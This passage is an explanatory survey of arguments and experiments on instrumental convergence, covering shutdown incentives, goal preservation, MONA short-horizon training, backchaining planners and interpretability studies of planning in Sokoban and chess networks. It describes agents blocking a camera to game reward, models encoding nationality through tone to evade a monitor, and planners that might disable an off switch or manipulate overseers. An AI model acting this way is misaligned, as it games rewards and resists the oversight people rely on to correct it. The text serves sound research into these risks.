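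A strict rule against choosing On brings the share down to zero whatever the utilities are, because no gain can outweigh the rule. But a rule covers only the actions it describes. Byrnes notes that a machine that wanted only to be virtuous might still build a ruthless paperclip maximiser, either by accident or because of how it defines virtue. A concern about conduct can also turn into a concern about the future. A model that only wants to give an honest answer now gains nothing by staying on, but it would gain something if it also wanted people to get honest answers next year and expected its replacement to be less honest.

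Byrnes is sceptical of the view, held by some people, that even an initially weak concern for the future will outweigh everything else as a machine gets smarter and reflects on what it wants. A machine that cares about following a norm would judge a plan to rewrite itself by its present preferences, so it would normally give a low rating to a plan that dropped the norm. This argument seems right, and it applies to most things a machine could care about.

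He does think that competition favours single-minded agents. All else equal, a machine that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about humans staying in control. Another participant in the discussion doubted even this, because an agent with one goal might do best by creating agents with other goals. For example, an agent that only wants to map one branch of mathematics might create researchers who enjoy mathematics in general, since they would need less supervision.

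### Goals that take time

Some goals require the agent to still be running later. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark uses this point to argue about human oversight, which he describes as a standing possibility that someone will stop the agent or change its goal.

The argument assumes that the agent has to keep running for some time to achieve its goal, and that the goal has to stay the same in the meantime. It also assumes that the agent is "settled", which means that it expects no benefit from human intervention, either as information about its goal or as correction of its mistakes. Let X* be how much the agent expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, v the probability that someone does, and L the average loss if they do. The agent then expects to achieve

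X* − v × L

Suppose a chess program's expected number of wins is 10 if nobody interferes, and there is a 20% chance of an interruption that would reduce it by 6. Its expected number of wins is then 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.8. Lowering the chance of interruption to 10% would raise this to 9.4, so the program has a reason to lower it if doing so loses fewer than 0.6 wins. If every way of lowering it loses more than that, the program still loses something to oversight but has no reason to act. Clark calls this a regret instead of an incentive.

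The result reverses if the agent isn't settled. Suppose a technician's visit takes up the time of one game but fixes a fault that would have kept the program from playing two. L is then −1, and the program does better with more visits.

Clark calls the claim "nearly analytic" once he has stated its conditions. That seems correct, but most of what we would like to know about a real machine is whether it meets those conditions. Requiring that the goal take time already assumes that the agent cares about later outcomes. It also excludes goals that the agent can finish early or hand over. A robot that can order coffee by phone doesn't need to be running when the coffee arrives. Whether training produces settled agents with goals that take time is an empirical question, and Clark acknowledges that it is contested.

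Clark also assumes that the agent meets all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The direction of the result seems to require only that the program prefer more expected wins to fewer when nothing else differs, which is a much weaker assumption. But Clark accepts that the argument doesn't apply to Thornley's agents, which have no preference between shorter and longer runs.

He then considers agents with good goals. A machine whose goal is human flourishing can't achieve it by killing people, but it could still gain by manipulating the few who can switch it off so that they never do. If it adds up everyone's welfare equally, ruining the lives of 1,000 overseers in a population of 8 billion reduces the total by only about one eight-millionth. The loss is much larger if everyone is worse off under a machine that nobody can hold to account. And if the machine treats people's autonomy as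 a rule it must not break, instead of one more quantity to add up, no gain elsewhere can justify the manipulation. The earlier distinction between an aversion and a strict rule matters far more here because the population is so large.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

Clark treats a change of goal as a loss, and Bostrom includes keeping one's final goals in his list of convergent means. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to your ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing your ends for reasons. Instrumental convergence is a claim about means. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take a necessary means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that goal.

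Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice a friend offers her. Nobody offered her cake on Monday while she still had the goal, so she never failed at a goal she held.

The obvious reply is that on Monday night Ronya could foresee the refusal. By the goal she held then, abandoning it leads to one failure and keeping it leads to none. The disagreement comes down to which values an agent uses to judge later states. Let sₜ be the state at time t, V₀ the agent's values now, and Vₜ its values at time t. An agent could try to maximise either of these sums:

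- Σ V₀(sₜ), which judges every later state by the agent's present values
- Σ Vₜ(sₜ), which judges each state by whatever values the agent has at the time

Suppose a chess program has won 4 games by noon and could switch its goal from winning to drawing. It expects to achieve whichever result it aims for in 6 more games. By its current goal, it ends up with 10 successes if it keeps that goal and 4 if it switches. If it instead judges each game by the goal it has during that game, it gets 10 successes either way and has no reason to keep its current goal.

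The timing problem therefore seems to affect only agents that judge each later state by the goal they will have by then. An agent that judges the future by its current goal still has a reason to keep that goal. Southan and colleagues claim only that it wouldn't be irrational, in the relevant sense, for machines to abandon their goals, not that they will. This standard also seems to extend to shutdown. A machine that is off has no goals, so the chess program wouldn't be failing at one by not playing.

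In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic expected people to build machines that judge the future by their present values, since humans are roughly like that, current AI systems seem to be a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. Another thought the dispute was mostly about the word "goal", and said the machines to worry about are those that want something in the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Neither reply refutes the paper's narrow claim that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to care what happens after its goal changes. But an agent that does care has a reason to prevent the change.

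### Training with a short horizon

Byrnes suspects that people almost exclusively do things that are immediately rewarding. Even saving for a house may be immediately rewarding, because other people may approve of the plan as soon as they hear about it, and of each step as it happens. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a way of training AI systems that works much like this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

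Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that lead to high total reward over a whole episode. MONA trains it using only the immediate reward for each action and an approval score. The score is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the action's results. The system can learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can foresee those benefits.

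Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a simple causal model, that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval it receives for that action, but has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about its action.

One of their experiments is similar to the shutdown problem. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid, gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and loses 0.01 points for each step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent has up to 50 steps to push a box in front of the camera, which keeps the episode going, and then push both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera earns no points in itself and is useful only because it gives the agent more time.

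The researchers varied how many steps ahead the training optimised. With accurate approval scores, agents trained with a horizon of one step pushed in a single box, while agents trained with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without cheating. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, agents began to do it only at longer horizons.

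They also trained neural networks on this task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the success rates in the first two rows of the table from their published data, without repeating the training. The last row is from Heath's own small experiment, which replaced the perfect approval scores with scores from a learned model.

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
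|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows differ greatly, and a further test suggests that this isn't just because the MONA agents never discovered the trick. Farquhar and colleagues started with a network that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. The last row is much weaker evidence because Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that usually fails at the task may also not have learned how to cheat.

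A short horizon doesn't help if the approval score depends on later results. In another experiment, a language model summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to decide whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

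Models with ordinary training scored higher than this by writing more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, a bias the monitor didn't catch. Models trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect the models' performance. But when the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary, the MONA models also learned to convey nationality through tone.

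MONA also has a drawback, because a system can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. They present the method as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones.

Training a system over a short horizon does not guarantee that it will care only about the short term. A language model trained to predict one word at a time can still write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues accept that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue longer schemes that its training never rewarded.

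## Planning and backchaining without a utility function

The agents discussed so far all compare outcomes in some way, even if their rankings have gaps or they settle for less than the best. But a program can plan without comparing outcomes. It can start from a single outcome, such as a finished report, and work back to the steps that would bring it about. If a program like this tends to gather resources and keep itself running, the argument for instrumental convergence requires only this kind of planning, which is a small part of what a utility maximiser does.

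### An exchange from 2018

The idea that this might be enough comes from a reply to a 2018 forum post, *Against Instrumental Convergence*. The post argues that instrumental convergence depends on a false premise, that agents must have goals. It describes a search through possible programs for one that can run a paperclip factory well enough to pass a test. One of the programs that pass may go on to fill the universe with paperclips, but others will shut down when they have nothing better to do, sit in an empty loop, or write bad Harry Potter fan fiction. The post predicts that very few will go beyond what the test required.

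One commenter replied that convergence applies to roughly anything that does something like backchaining, and sketched what they called a poor proof. With a premise that they supplied later in the exchange, the argument is:

1. A program that solves hard problems probably predicts consequences or backchains, because doing so is very useful.
2. Such a program can recognise that gaining power would let it choose from many more futures.
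3. The program moves towards one of the futures it imagines.
4. Most of the futures it might move towards require it to gain power first.
5. So the program will probably try to gain power.

In step 3, the program goes from understanding that power is useful to choosing it. The commenter's first version left this step out and held only that, however the program made decisions, its choice could easily be one of the huge number of outcomes that power makes possible. The post's author objected that understanding consequences "implies nothing about the behavior" of a machine. For example, a paperclip maker might know that destroying the earth could yield paperclips, not care much about humans, and still not do it. The commenter then realised that they had been assuming a program that "implicitly moves toward an imagined realizable future", which they thought was much easier to get than one that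 picks a goal, finds the optimal plan and carries it out.

The objection succeeds against the first version, for the same reason that we can't infer anything about a weather model's behaviour from its forecasts. Once we add step 3, the weak point is step 4, which depends on what determines which future the program moves towards. If it could equally well have been any possible future, most of those futures will require power. But if developers chose it, we need to know which one they chose. Step 4 therefore relies again on the assumption about retargetability.

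The post's author also took the commenter to be making something like an entropy argument, that powerful programs will end up in a dangerous state because the world has many dangerous states and few safe ones. The author answered that getting dangerous amounts of power is hard work and won't happen by accident. That is a good answer to the claim that programs will reach dangerous states by chance, but backchaining programs choose their steps to reach a destination. Suppose a program must take five correct steps in a row to stay switched on, with two options at each step. A program that picks every step at random succeeds in 1 of 32 attempts, or about 3%. A program that picks a destination at random and works back from it will take all five steps whenever its destination requires them.

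The commenter later asked how far one could weaken the description of a utility maximiser before convergence stopped applying, and suggested that backchaining might be the only assumption needed.

### How backchaining finds shared subgoals

Backchaining, as Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes it, repeats the question of what would bring something about until it reaches an action the agent can take. A simple version has four steps:

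1. Take the target. If it is already true, stop.
2. Otherwise, find an action that results in the target.
3. List everything the action needs that isn't true yet.
4. Treat each missing item as a new target and go back to step 1.

The program then carries out the actions in reverse order. Suppose a program runs errands for a small theatre, and its target is a forecast of ticket sales.

| Target | Action that results in it | What is missing |
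|---|---|---|
| A sales forecast | Run the forecast | Computing time |
| Computing time | Rent it | £200 |
| £200 | Draw on the theatre's account | Access to the account |
| Access to the account | Ask the manager | Nothing |

So the program asks the manager for access, takes out £200, rents the computing time and runs the forecast.

Now suppose that the program's target is a set of printed posters, which require £200 and a design that the program can draw itself. Booking a rehearsal hall for Thursday would also require £200. All three plans get the £200 in the same way, and each begins with a request for access to the account. The program never compares forecasts with posters. The plans share this subgoal because renting, printing and booking all cost money, which is a fact about the theatre's surroundings, not about the program's preferences.

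Some targets don't require access to the account. To make the stage dark, the program only has to turn off the lights. If we draw one of these four targets at random, the program asks for access to the account in 75% of cases, but that figure depends on which four targets we chose.

The four-outcome example works the same way. The agent's target is one of A, B, C and D, drawn at random, and the agent doesn't rank the other three. It has to choose On first to reach B, C or D, and Off to reach A. It therefore chooses On in 75% of cases, the same share as a maximiser with a full ranking.

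We could describe this agent as having a utility of 1 for its target and 0 for everything else, but it doesn't have to maximise expected utility when the results of its actions are uncertain. If it finds a plan that works 60% of the time before it finds one that works 90% of the time, it may use the first. It still needs a target to backchain from, so it must at least prefer one outcome to the absence of that outcome.

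A simple backchainer also stops acquiring resources once it has what its plan requires. The theatre's program has no use for a further £200 once it has rented the computing time, whereas a maximiser might seek a reserve in case prices rise, just as Bostrom's machine keeps checking its 32 paperclips. A backchainer in the position of the earlier agent, which could use resources to raise its chance of staying on from 50% to 90%, first needs a rule for when a condition counts as met. If the rule requires an 80% chance, the backchainer uses the resources and stops there. If 50% is enough, it does nothing. If the rule requires 99%, the backchainer keeps looking for more protection.

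Backchaining therefore supports Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents will pursue the usual means, about as well as maximising does. It gives much less support to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because how much power the agent seeks depends on how much its target requires, though a target such as "no one ever closes this theatre" could require a lot.

### Planning inside a chessboard

*Against Instrumental Convergence* gives a counterexample to the idea that planning towards imagined futures is enough for instrumental convergence. A chess program plans towards a future in which it wins, but if its search covers only chess moves, it won't find plans to resist being turned off, get more computing power, or drug its opponent. The Utrecht blog post from the first section makes much the same objection to Omohundro.

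Another participant answered that such a program would still show convergence within chess, because it would often carry out any subplan that was useful in many other chess plans. The programs that Beal and Smith studied fit this description, since they favoured positions with many available moves even though they valued positions at random. The post's author wasn't satisfied, because convergence within chess is harmless and Bostrom describes a machine that turns the earth into computing hardware to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in pure mathematics. Bostrom would presumably predict the same of a chess program.

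The two sides seem to have had different programs in mind. Bostrom's machine has a goal as narrow as chess, but its world model includes the earth and it can act on the earth. An ordinary chess program is limited by the range of its model and its options. Arbital calls such a program a consequentialist over a narrow domain, meaning that it selects actions by their predicted results but predicts only what happens on the board. A person can connect domains. A good move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which wins prize money, which pays for a rented car to drive to the supermarket for milk. Someone working back from the milk could arrive at the chess move, but only if their model covers all the steps between.

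Restricting a planner's options without restricting its world model gives less protection. Suppose a program can output only chess moves, but its world model includes a technician who never switches it off in the middle of a game. If its goal is to be running this evening, it can prolong the current game. The post's author accepted that this kind of restriction isn't very reliable for a planner that deals with the real world instead of a game.

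### What the planner has to know about itself

The theatre's program, as described so far, would never try to stay on, because its list of actions doesn't specify that it must be on to run the forecast. If the manager plans to switch it off at noon and the rented computers are available only at two, the program doesn't detect that it will be off when it needs to run the forecast.

Arbital's requirement that a system understand itself as a program that does better with more resources fills this gap. Suppose we add "this program is running at two o'clock" to the conditions the forecast needs. The planned shutdown would leave that condition unmet, so the program searches for an action that would restore it. It might ask the manager to wait, rent different computers in the morning or disable the switch. The procedure alone doesn't determine which it finds first. If its target were a dark stage,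 it could turn the lights off right away, and the shutdown at noon wouldn't matter.

Arbital also spells out what we assume when we infer that a paperclip maximiser would improve its own mind if it could:

- It can predict the results of improving itself and of not doing so.
- It predicts more paperclips in the first case and fewer in the second.
- It ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain.
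- It takes the action that it predicts will lead to more paperclips.

A backchainer needs slightly less, because it can replace the count of paperclips with a test of whether it has reached its target and use any plan that passes. Arbital adds that a coherent agent needs a utility function when its predictions are uncertain, which is the coherence argument again. Even if that argument worked, it would concern how well the agent handles gambles, and an incoherent planner can still notice that it needs to be running at two.

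*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) tries to make the case for concern without relying on utility maximisation. Besides advanced capabilities, it requires a system to have agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system with agentic planning makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. It also has strategic awareness if those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Such a system could predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could, and it would have to use that knowledge in its planning.

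To count as an agentic planner for Carlsmith, a system only has to behave enough like a planner for us to predict its behaviour by treating it as one. It needn't maximise expected utility, contain an explicit objective function or plan all the time, and its objectives needn't be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances. A thermostat isn't a planner, but he counts AlphaGo as one, along with MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. Although AlphaGo plans, it isn't strategically aware, because its models don't extend beyond the Go board. His conditions therefore avoid the chess objection by excluding the programs it is about.

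Carlsmith expects that systems that meet the conditions and plan in pursuit of problematic objectives will, by default, also seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. He presents this as an empirical claim and describes how it could be false. For example, a system managing an electrical grid might want to supply only town A, when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. It plans strategically to do this but never considers plans that involve seeking power. Training might produce such a system, because developers will presumably penalise the power-seeking they can see. But Carlsmith calls this a "delicate dance", because the system would have to ignore these plans consistently while having a model that shows they would work.

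If the theatre's program chooses from a fixed list of actions, a developer can delete "disable the switch", and the program will never do it. If the program works out new actions from a broad world model, it can still find another action with the same effect after one is deleted. The developer would then have to remove a whole kind of plan without damaging the knowledge that makes the program useful, which might be delicate.

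People seem to manage something similar. Carlsmith discusses researcher Ben Garfinkel's suggestion that people rarely consider murder when making plans, perhaps because they have learned not to. Carlsmith replies that murder hardly ever serves people's objectives anyway, partly because most people think it is wrong, so they lose little by not considering it. He expects people to consider it more often where it would regularly serve their objectives.

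He gives a similar answer to the objection that people understand power and make plans, yet mostly don't seek much power. For most people, trying to start a billion-dollar company isn't worth the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, how much power a planner seeks depends on how much effort it takes and what else the planner values, as in the earlier example of an agent with an aversion to resisting shutdown.

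Carlsmith says this part of his argument is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead. A system might fit a loose definition of planning without planning reliably enough for us to predict that it will seek power whenever power would help. This is a good worry, and it also applies to the 2018 argument. Using backchaining somewhere is a much weaker property than always acting on its results, and only the stronger property gets us to step 3.

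### Reinforcement without foresight

Backchaining isn't strictly necessary either. In Arbital's exception from the first section, training reinforces behaviour that happened to accompany an increase in computing power. Arbital calls such a system pseudoconsequentialist. It behaves in some ways as if it chose actions for their results, but it makes no explicit predictions. For example, a program that learns to play the video game Pong may not predict what moving the paddle will do. It repeats whatever won last time, which works because the game stays the same.

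Natural selection is a much more powerful case. Spiders weave webs that catch prey, though nothing predicted that they would. Arbital points out that the difference between this process and real foresight shows when the environment changes. Selection favoured human desires that led to reproduction, and it didn't adjust at once when people started using birth control.

Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated environment containing blocks and ramps. The agents were rewarded only for hiding or for finding the other team, yet both teams learned to take control of these objects. The hiders even learned to lock away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use them to get over the walls. Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much planning was involved. The experiment shows that a trained system can learn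 to seize resources without being rewarded for having them, but it doesn't show whether the same agents would have recognised the value of a new kind of object before trying it.

This matters for predictions about shutdown. *Against Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent will learn to resist being turned off if this sometimes happens in training and leaves it without reward, but that otherwise it probably won't. Likewise, if a random change made AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, try to get more computing power, training would tend to remove the change because it wouldn't help the program win its training games. Both predictions are sensible for a system that only repeats what has worked, but they are much less reliable for one that also backchains, since it can work out the first time it encounters an off switch that being off would prevent it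 from finishing its task.

Carlsmith offers a version of the argument that mentions neither planning nor objectives. If a system promotes a certain kind of outcome in a wide range of circumstances, we may have reason to expect it to do the same in some new circumstance. If we do, and seeking power there would promote the outcome, we should expect the system to seek power. The argument depends almost entirely on whether the behaviour carries over. He adds that the argument is weaker if developers trained the system to achieve its results without observable power-seeking of this kind.

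### Whether the danger is in the plans

Rob Bensinger argues in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that even asking how a system chooses gives too much weight to the agent. He imagines picking a plan at random, with shorter plans more likely, from all the plans one could write down that would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as inventing a way to run fast copies of human brains on computers. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

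He gives three reasons. Success at something this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that would also make many other dangerous things possible. A plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. Humans are potential threats because they could build a rival AI, and their bodies, food, water and air are resources. He concludes that "the danger is in the cognitive work" and not in some special feature of agents.

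Turner disputes this in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, where he uses "psychology" for anything that affects how an AI works out its next action. He separates two claims:

- Instrumental convergence is about goals. Most goals give an AI reason to take similar actions, such as seeking power.
- Success-conditioned convergence is about plans. Most of the plans that achieve some hard goal involve dangerous behaviour.

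The errand program shows how much these can differ. Three of its four possible targets require access to the theatre's account, so 75% of them converge on getting it. Suppose ten plans would achieve one target, the sales forecast. One is to ask the manager for access, and the other nine are different ways to break into the account. Then 90% of the successful plans involve a break-in. If we discover another fifty ways to break in, this figure rises to 98%, but the 75% doesn't change.

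We can't tell from either figure how often the program will break in. If it asks permission first and the manager says yes, it never breaks in. If it picks one of the ten plans at random, it breaks in 90% of the time. With Bensinger's preference for shorter plans, the result depends on how strong the preference is. Suppose the plan that asks permission has four steps and each of the others has six. The program breaks in 69% of the time if each extra step halves a plan's probability, and 8% of the time if each extra step divides it by ten.

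Critics raised this problem when Bensinger's argument first appeared. In the discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope pointed out that we can describe any way of generating plans as random sampling from some distribution, so Bensinger has to specify which distribution he means and how it differs from the human one. Another participant didn't see why most short plans would be lethal if all we know is that they succeed. Richard Ngo objected to the framing because he was worried about agents that try to achieve goals, and thought it plainly false to call that worry a misconception.

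Another commenter defended Bensinger's emphasis, arguing that convergence is a property of problems and not of agency. But Bensinger concedes in a footnote to his original argument that neither randomly sampled plans nor plans by brilliant humans approximate machine-learning systems particularly well. He argues that we trust ordinary plans because they are weak or come from human minds, and that we can't count on either with a capable machine. Pope argued that training on human writing gives networks at least some human-like tendencies, which makes this partly an empirical question.

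Turner accepts that reality limits which plans will work, but reality doesn't determine which of them a system picks. Suppose the best safe plan for some task has a 60% chance of success and the best dangerous one has a 90% chance. The 30-point difference is a fact about the world, and Turner calls such a difference the alignment tax. A system that chooses plans only by their chance of success will take the dangerous one, while a system that rules out dangerous plans will take the safe one and fail more often. The danger would lie in the task itself only if no safe plan could succeed. One reader of Turner's post gave the example of rocks, which nobody expects to seize power because they have no purposes that power would serve.

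Turner seems to be right about this. Another reason to agree with him is that Bensinger's random plan depends on a goal, because we throw away every plan that fails to reach the target. Like step 3 of the 2018 argument, that filter selects actions by where they lead. Bensinger's argument still gives a reason to worry about any process that selects hard for success and nothing else. Turner allows for the conjecture that strong optimisation for success will by default produce systems that choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them.

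### A plan generator with no wants of its own

Suppose the theatre's program only prints plans. The manager types in a target, reads the plan and decides what to do. For three of the four targets, the plan still includes getting access to the account, although the program doesn't want money. The strongest part of Bensinger's argument is that a plan can contain the usual intermediate steps even if the program that produced it has no use for them.

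This doesn't mean the program will try to get access or resist being switched off. If the manager carries out the plan by hand, the program can be off once the plan is printed. A good plan protects whatever its execution depends on, which here is the manager. Carlsmith accordingly excludes systems that merely generate plans from his definition of agentic planning. His example is a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request. The plan describes how to reach an objective, but the model didn't choose its output to promote an objective of its own.

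Arbital observes that many proposals for using "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, involve asking them for plans that people then carry out. The main protection is then the manager's judgement, which is weaker if she can't understand the plan. She may also get tired of typing in the steps and connect the printer to a second program that executes each line as it arrives. Neither program pursues an objective by itself, but together they make plans and act on them. Carlsmith's definition explicitly allows an agentic planner to consist of parts that aren't agentic planners. If the plan then requires a revised forecast every week, the plan generator has to keep running too.

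## Whether trained networks plan without being built to

We know the theatre's program backchains because a programmer wrote it to do so. Nobody writes the procedure that a neural network follows. Developers choose an objective, such as winning games or predicting the next word, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network scores well. Researchers therefore have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it plans.

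### The objective and the network

Suppose we reward a network for reaching the exit of a maze. After each attempt, the training algorithm uses the reward to change the weights. Once training stops, the reward has no further role, and the network just turns what it observes into moves.

Several different networks could get full marks on the same maze. One might have memorised a move for every square, another might head for the green sign above the exit, and a third might contain a map and use it to work out a route. We can't tell them apart by their scores unless we change the maze. If we block a corridor, the memoriser walks into the block, while the planner finds another way round. If we move the sign, the sign-follower follows it, like the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

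Only the planner has a world model and a way of searching for plans, but it needn't contain the reward we trained it with. It could be looking for the exit, the sign or the far corner. This is why Turner came to doubt that theorems about maximising a reward function apply to networks trained with that function.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The most detailed evidence that networks can learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit world model, but its three layers each run three times before every move, which gives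 it room for repeated computation.

Earlier researchers had noticed that agents of this type solve more levels when given extra time before their first move. Planning could explain this, but so might a good set of rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues set a stricter test, under which an agent counts as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

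To find the plans, the researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square, yet they did far better than probes that read the board itself. This suggests that the predictions were already in the network and the probes weren't working them out.

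The predictions can be drawn as arrows on the board, where they form paths that connect boxes to targets. The paths grow while the network computes. Some extend forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, which is a simple kind of backchaining. For example, suppose a box must move right from square 1 to a target on square 7, and each round of computation adds one push at each end. In three rounds, the forward path adds the pushes from squares 1, 2 and 3. The backward path adds the pushes from squares 6, 5 and 4, because a box that arrives on square 7 must come from 6, which it must reach from 5, and so on. The two paths then meet after three rounds, whereas a search in one direction would take six.

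Bush and colleagues also found cases where the network started on an obvious route, then dropped it for a longer one that worked. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate with each round of computation.

Probes can find information that a network doesn't use, so the researchers also tested the effect of changing the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then altered the network's activity to represent "never" on squares along the short route and a move towards the long one. The table gives the share of 200 levels of each type that the agent then solved by the long route, averaged over five probes, with random changes of similar size for comparison.

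| Change to the network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, using the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, using the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

So the plans affect what the agent does. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

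### How the Sokoban network builds its plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed the inside of a network of the same type. They identified 59 of the 96 channels in its layers as "path channels", which hold the plan. Each channel stores one number per square. When they erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

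Some channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict later moves, up to the end of the episode. The weights that connect the channels extend each path one square at a time in the direction of the push, so they contain part of a world model. When a path runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along the path and erases it, which lets another path replace it.

The network doesn't seem to have copied its reward. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points per step, so a copy of the reward would give longer routes a lower value, but the path channels don't record length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects first. If each end of a path grows by one square per round, a six-push route connects after three rounds and a ten-push route after five. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

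They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced that term in 2019 for an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The label seems fair if the goal is getting boxes onto targets. They also compare the path channels to a value function, because stronger paths suppress weaker ones. But a network that takes whichever route connects first is closer to the backchainer that uses the first plan it finds than to a utility maximiser. The Sokoban studies are therefore evidence that the networks have a world model and backchain over ten or more moves, but not that they have a complete ranking of outcomes.

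The network may even acquire a resource, computing time, by giving up a little reward. Taufeeque and colleagues had found that it often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during the pause. Each step of the pause reduces its reward by 0.1 points. But training would have reinforced useful pauses directly, so the pauses are no better evidence of foresight than the locked ramps in the hide-and-seek experiment.

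### Look-ahead in chess, and what overrides it

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally plans by explicit search, trying out sequences of moves while a neural network suggests which ones to explore. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network has 15 layers and passes each position through them once to suggest a move.

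Its training objective was to match how often the search had tried each move in games that the engine played against itself. It therefore learned to imitate a planner's output, which it might have done by recognising patterns. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, summarise the earlier study's evidence that the network also looks ahead. It used 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, each with a single best line of play that is hard to judge without considering later moves:

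- Replacing the network's activity at one square with activity from a slightly different position had an unusually large effect if a later move in the solution ended on that square.
- Removing a single link between the squares where the first and third moves end also had an unusually large effect.
- Probes could predict the third move from the network's activity.

The third move is the player's own second move, after the opponent's reply. The study is therefore evidence that the network has a world model of chess covering at least three moves, and that this model affects which move it chooses. The study examined only the moves of the correct solution, so it doesn't show how many alternatives the network considers.

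Sandmann and colleagues then found that the network often works out the right move but suggests another. They calculated which move it would suggest after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output didn't. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. The solution ended in checkmate in 45.6% of them, and most solutions involved giving up a piece, but the later layers increasingly favoured safer moves. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

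This matters for the 2018 argument, in which a program moves towards one of the futures it imagines. The chess network represents a path to checkmate, then suggests a quiet move because quiet moves are usually right in such positions. Carlsmith's worry that a system might plan without reliably acting on its plans is therefore realistic, even for a network whose only job is to suggest good moves. Here a preference for safety overrode the plan, and developers would like roughly the same to happen in a system that finds a plan to avoid shutdown. But the researchers could remove much of that preference's effect by changing the network's activity.

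### Rhymes in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Much of its training consists of predicting the next token, which doesn't obviously require looking further ahead. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether it plans ahead, because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes and makes sense.

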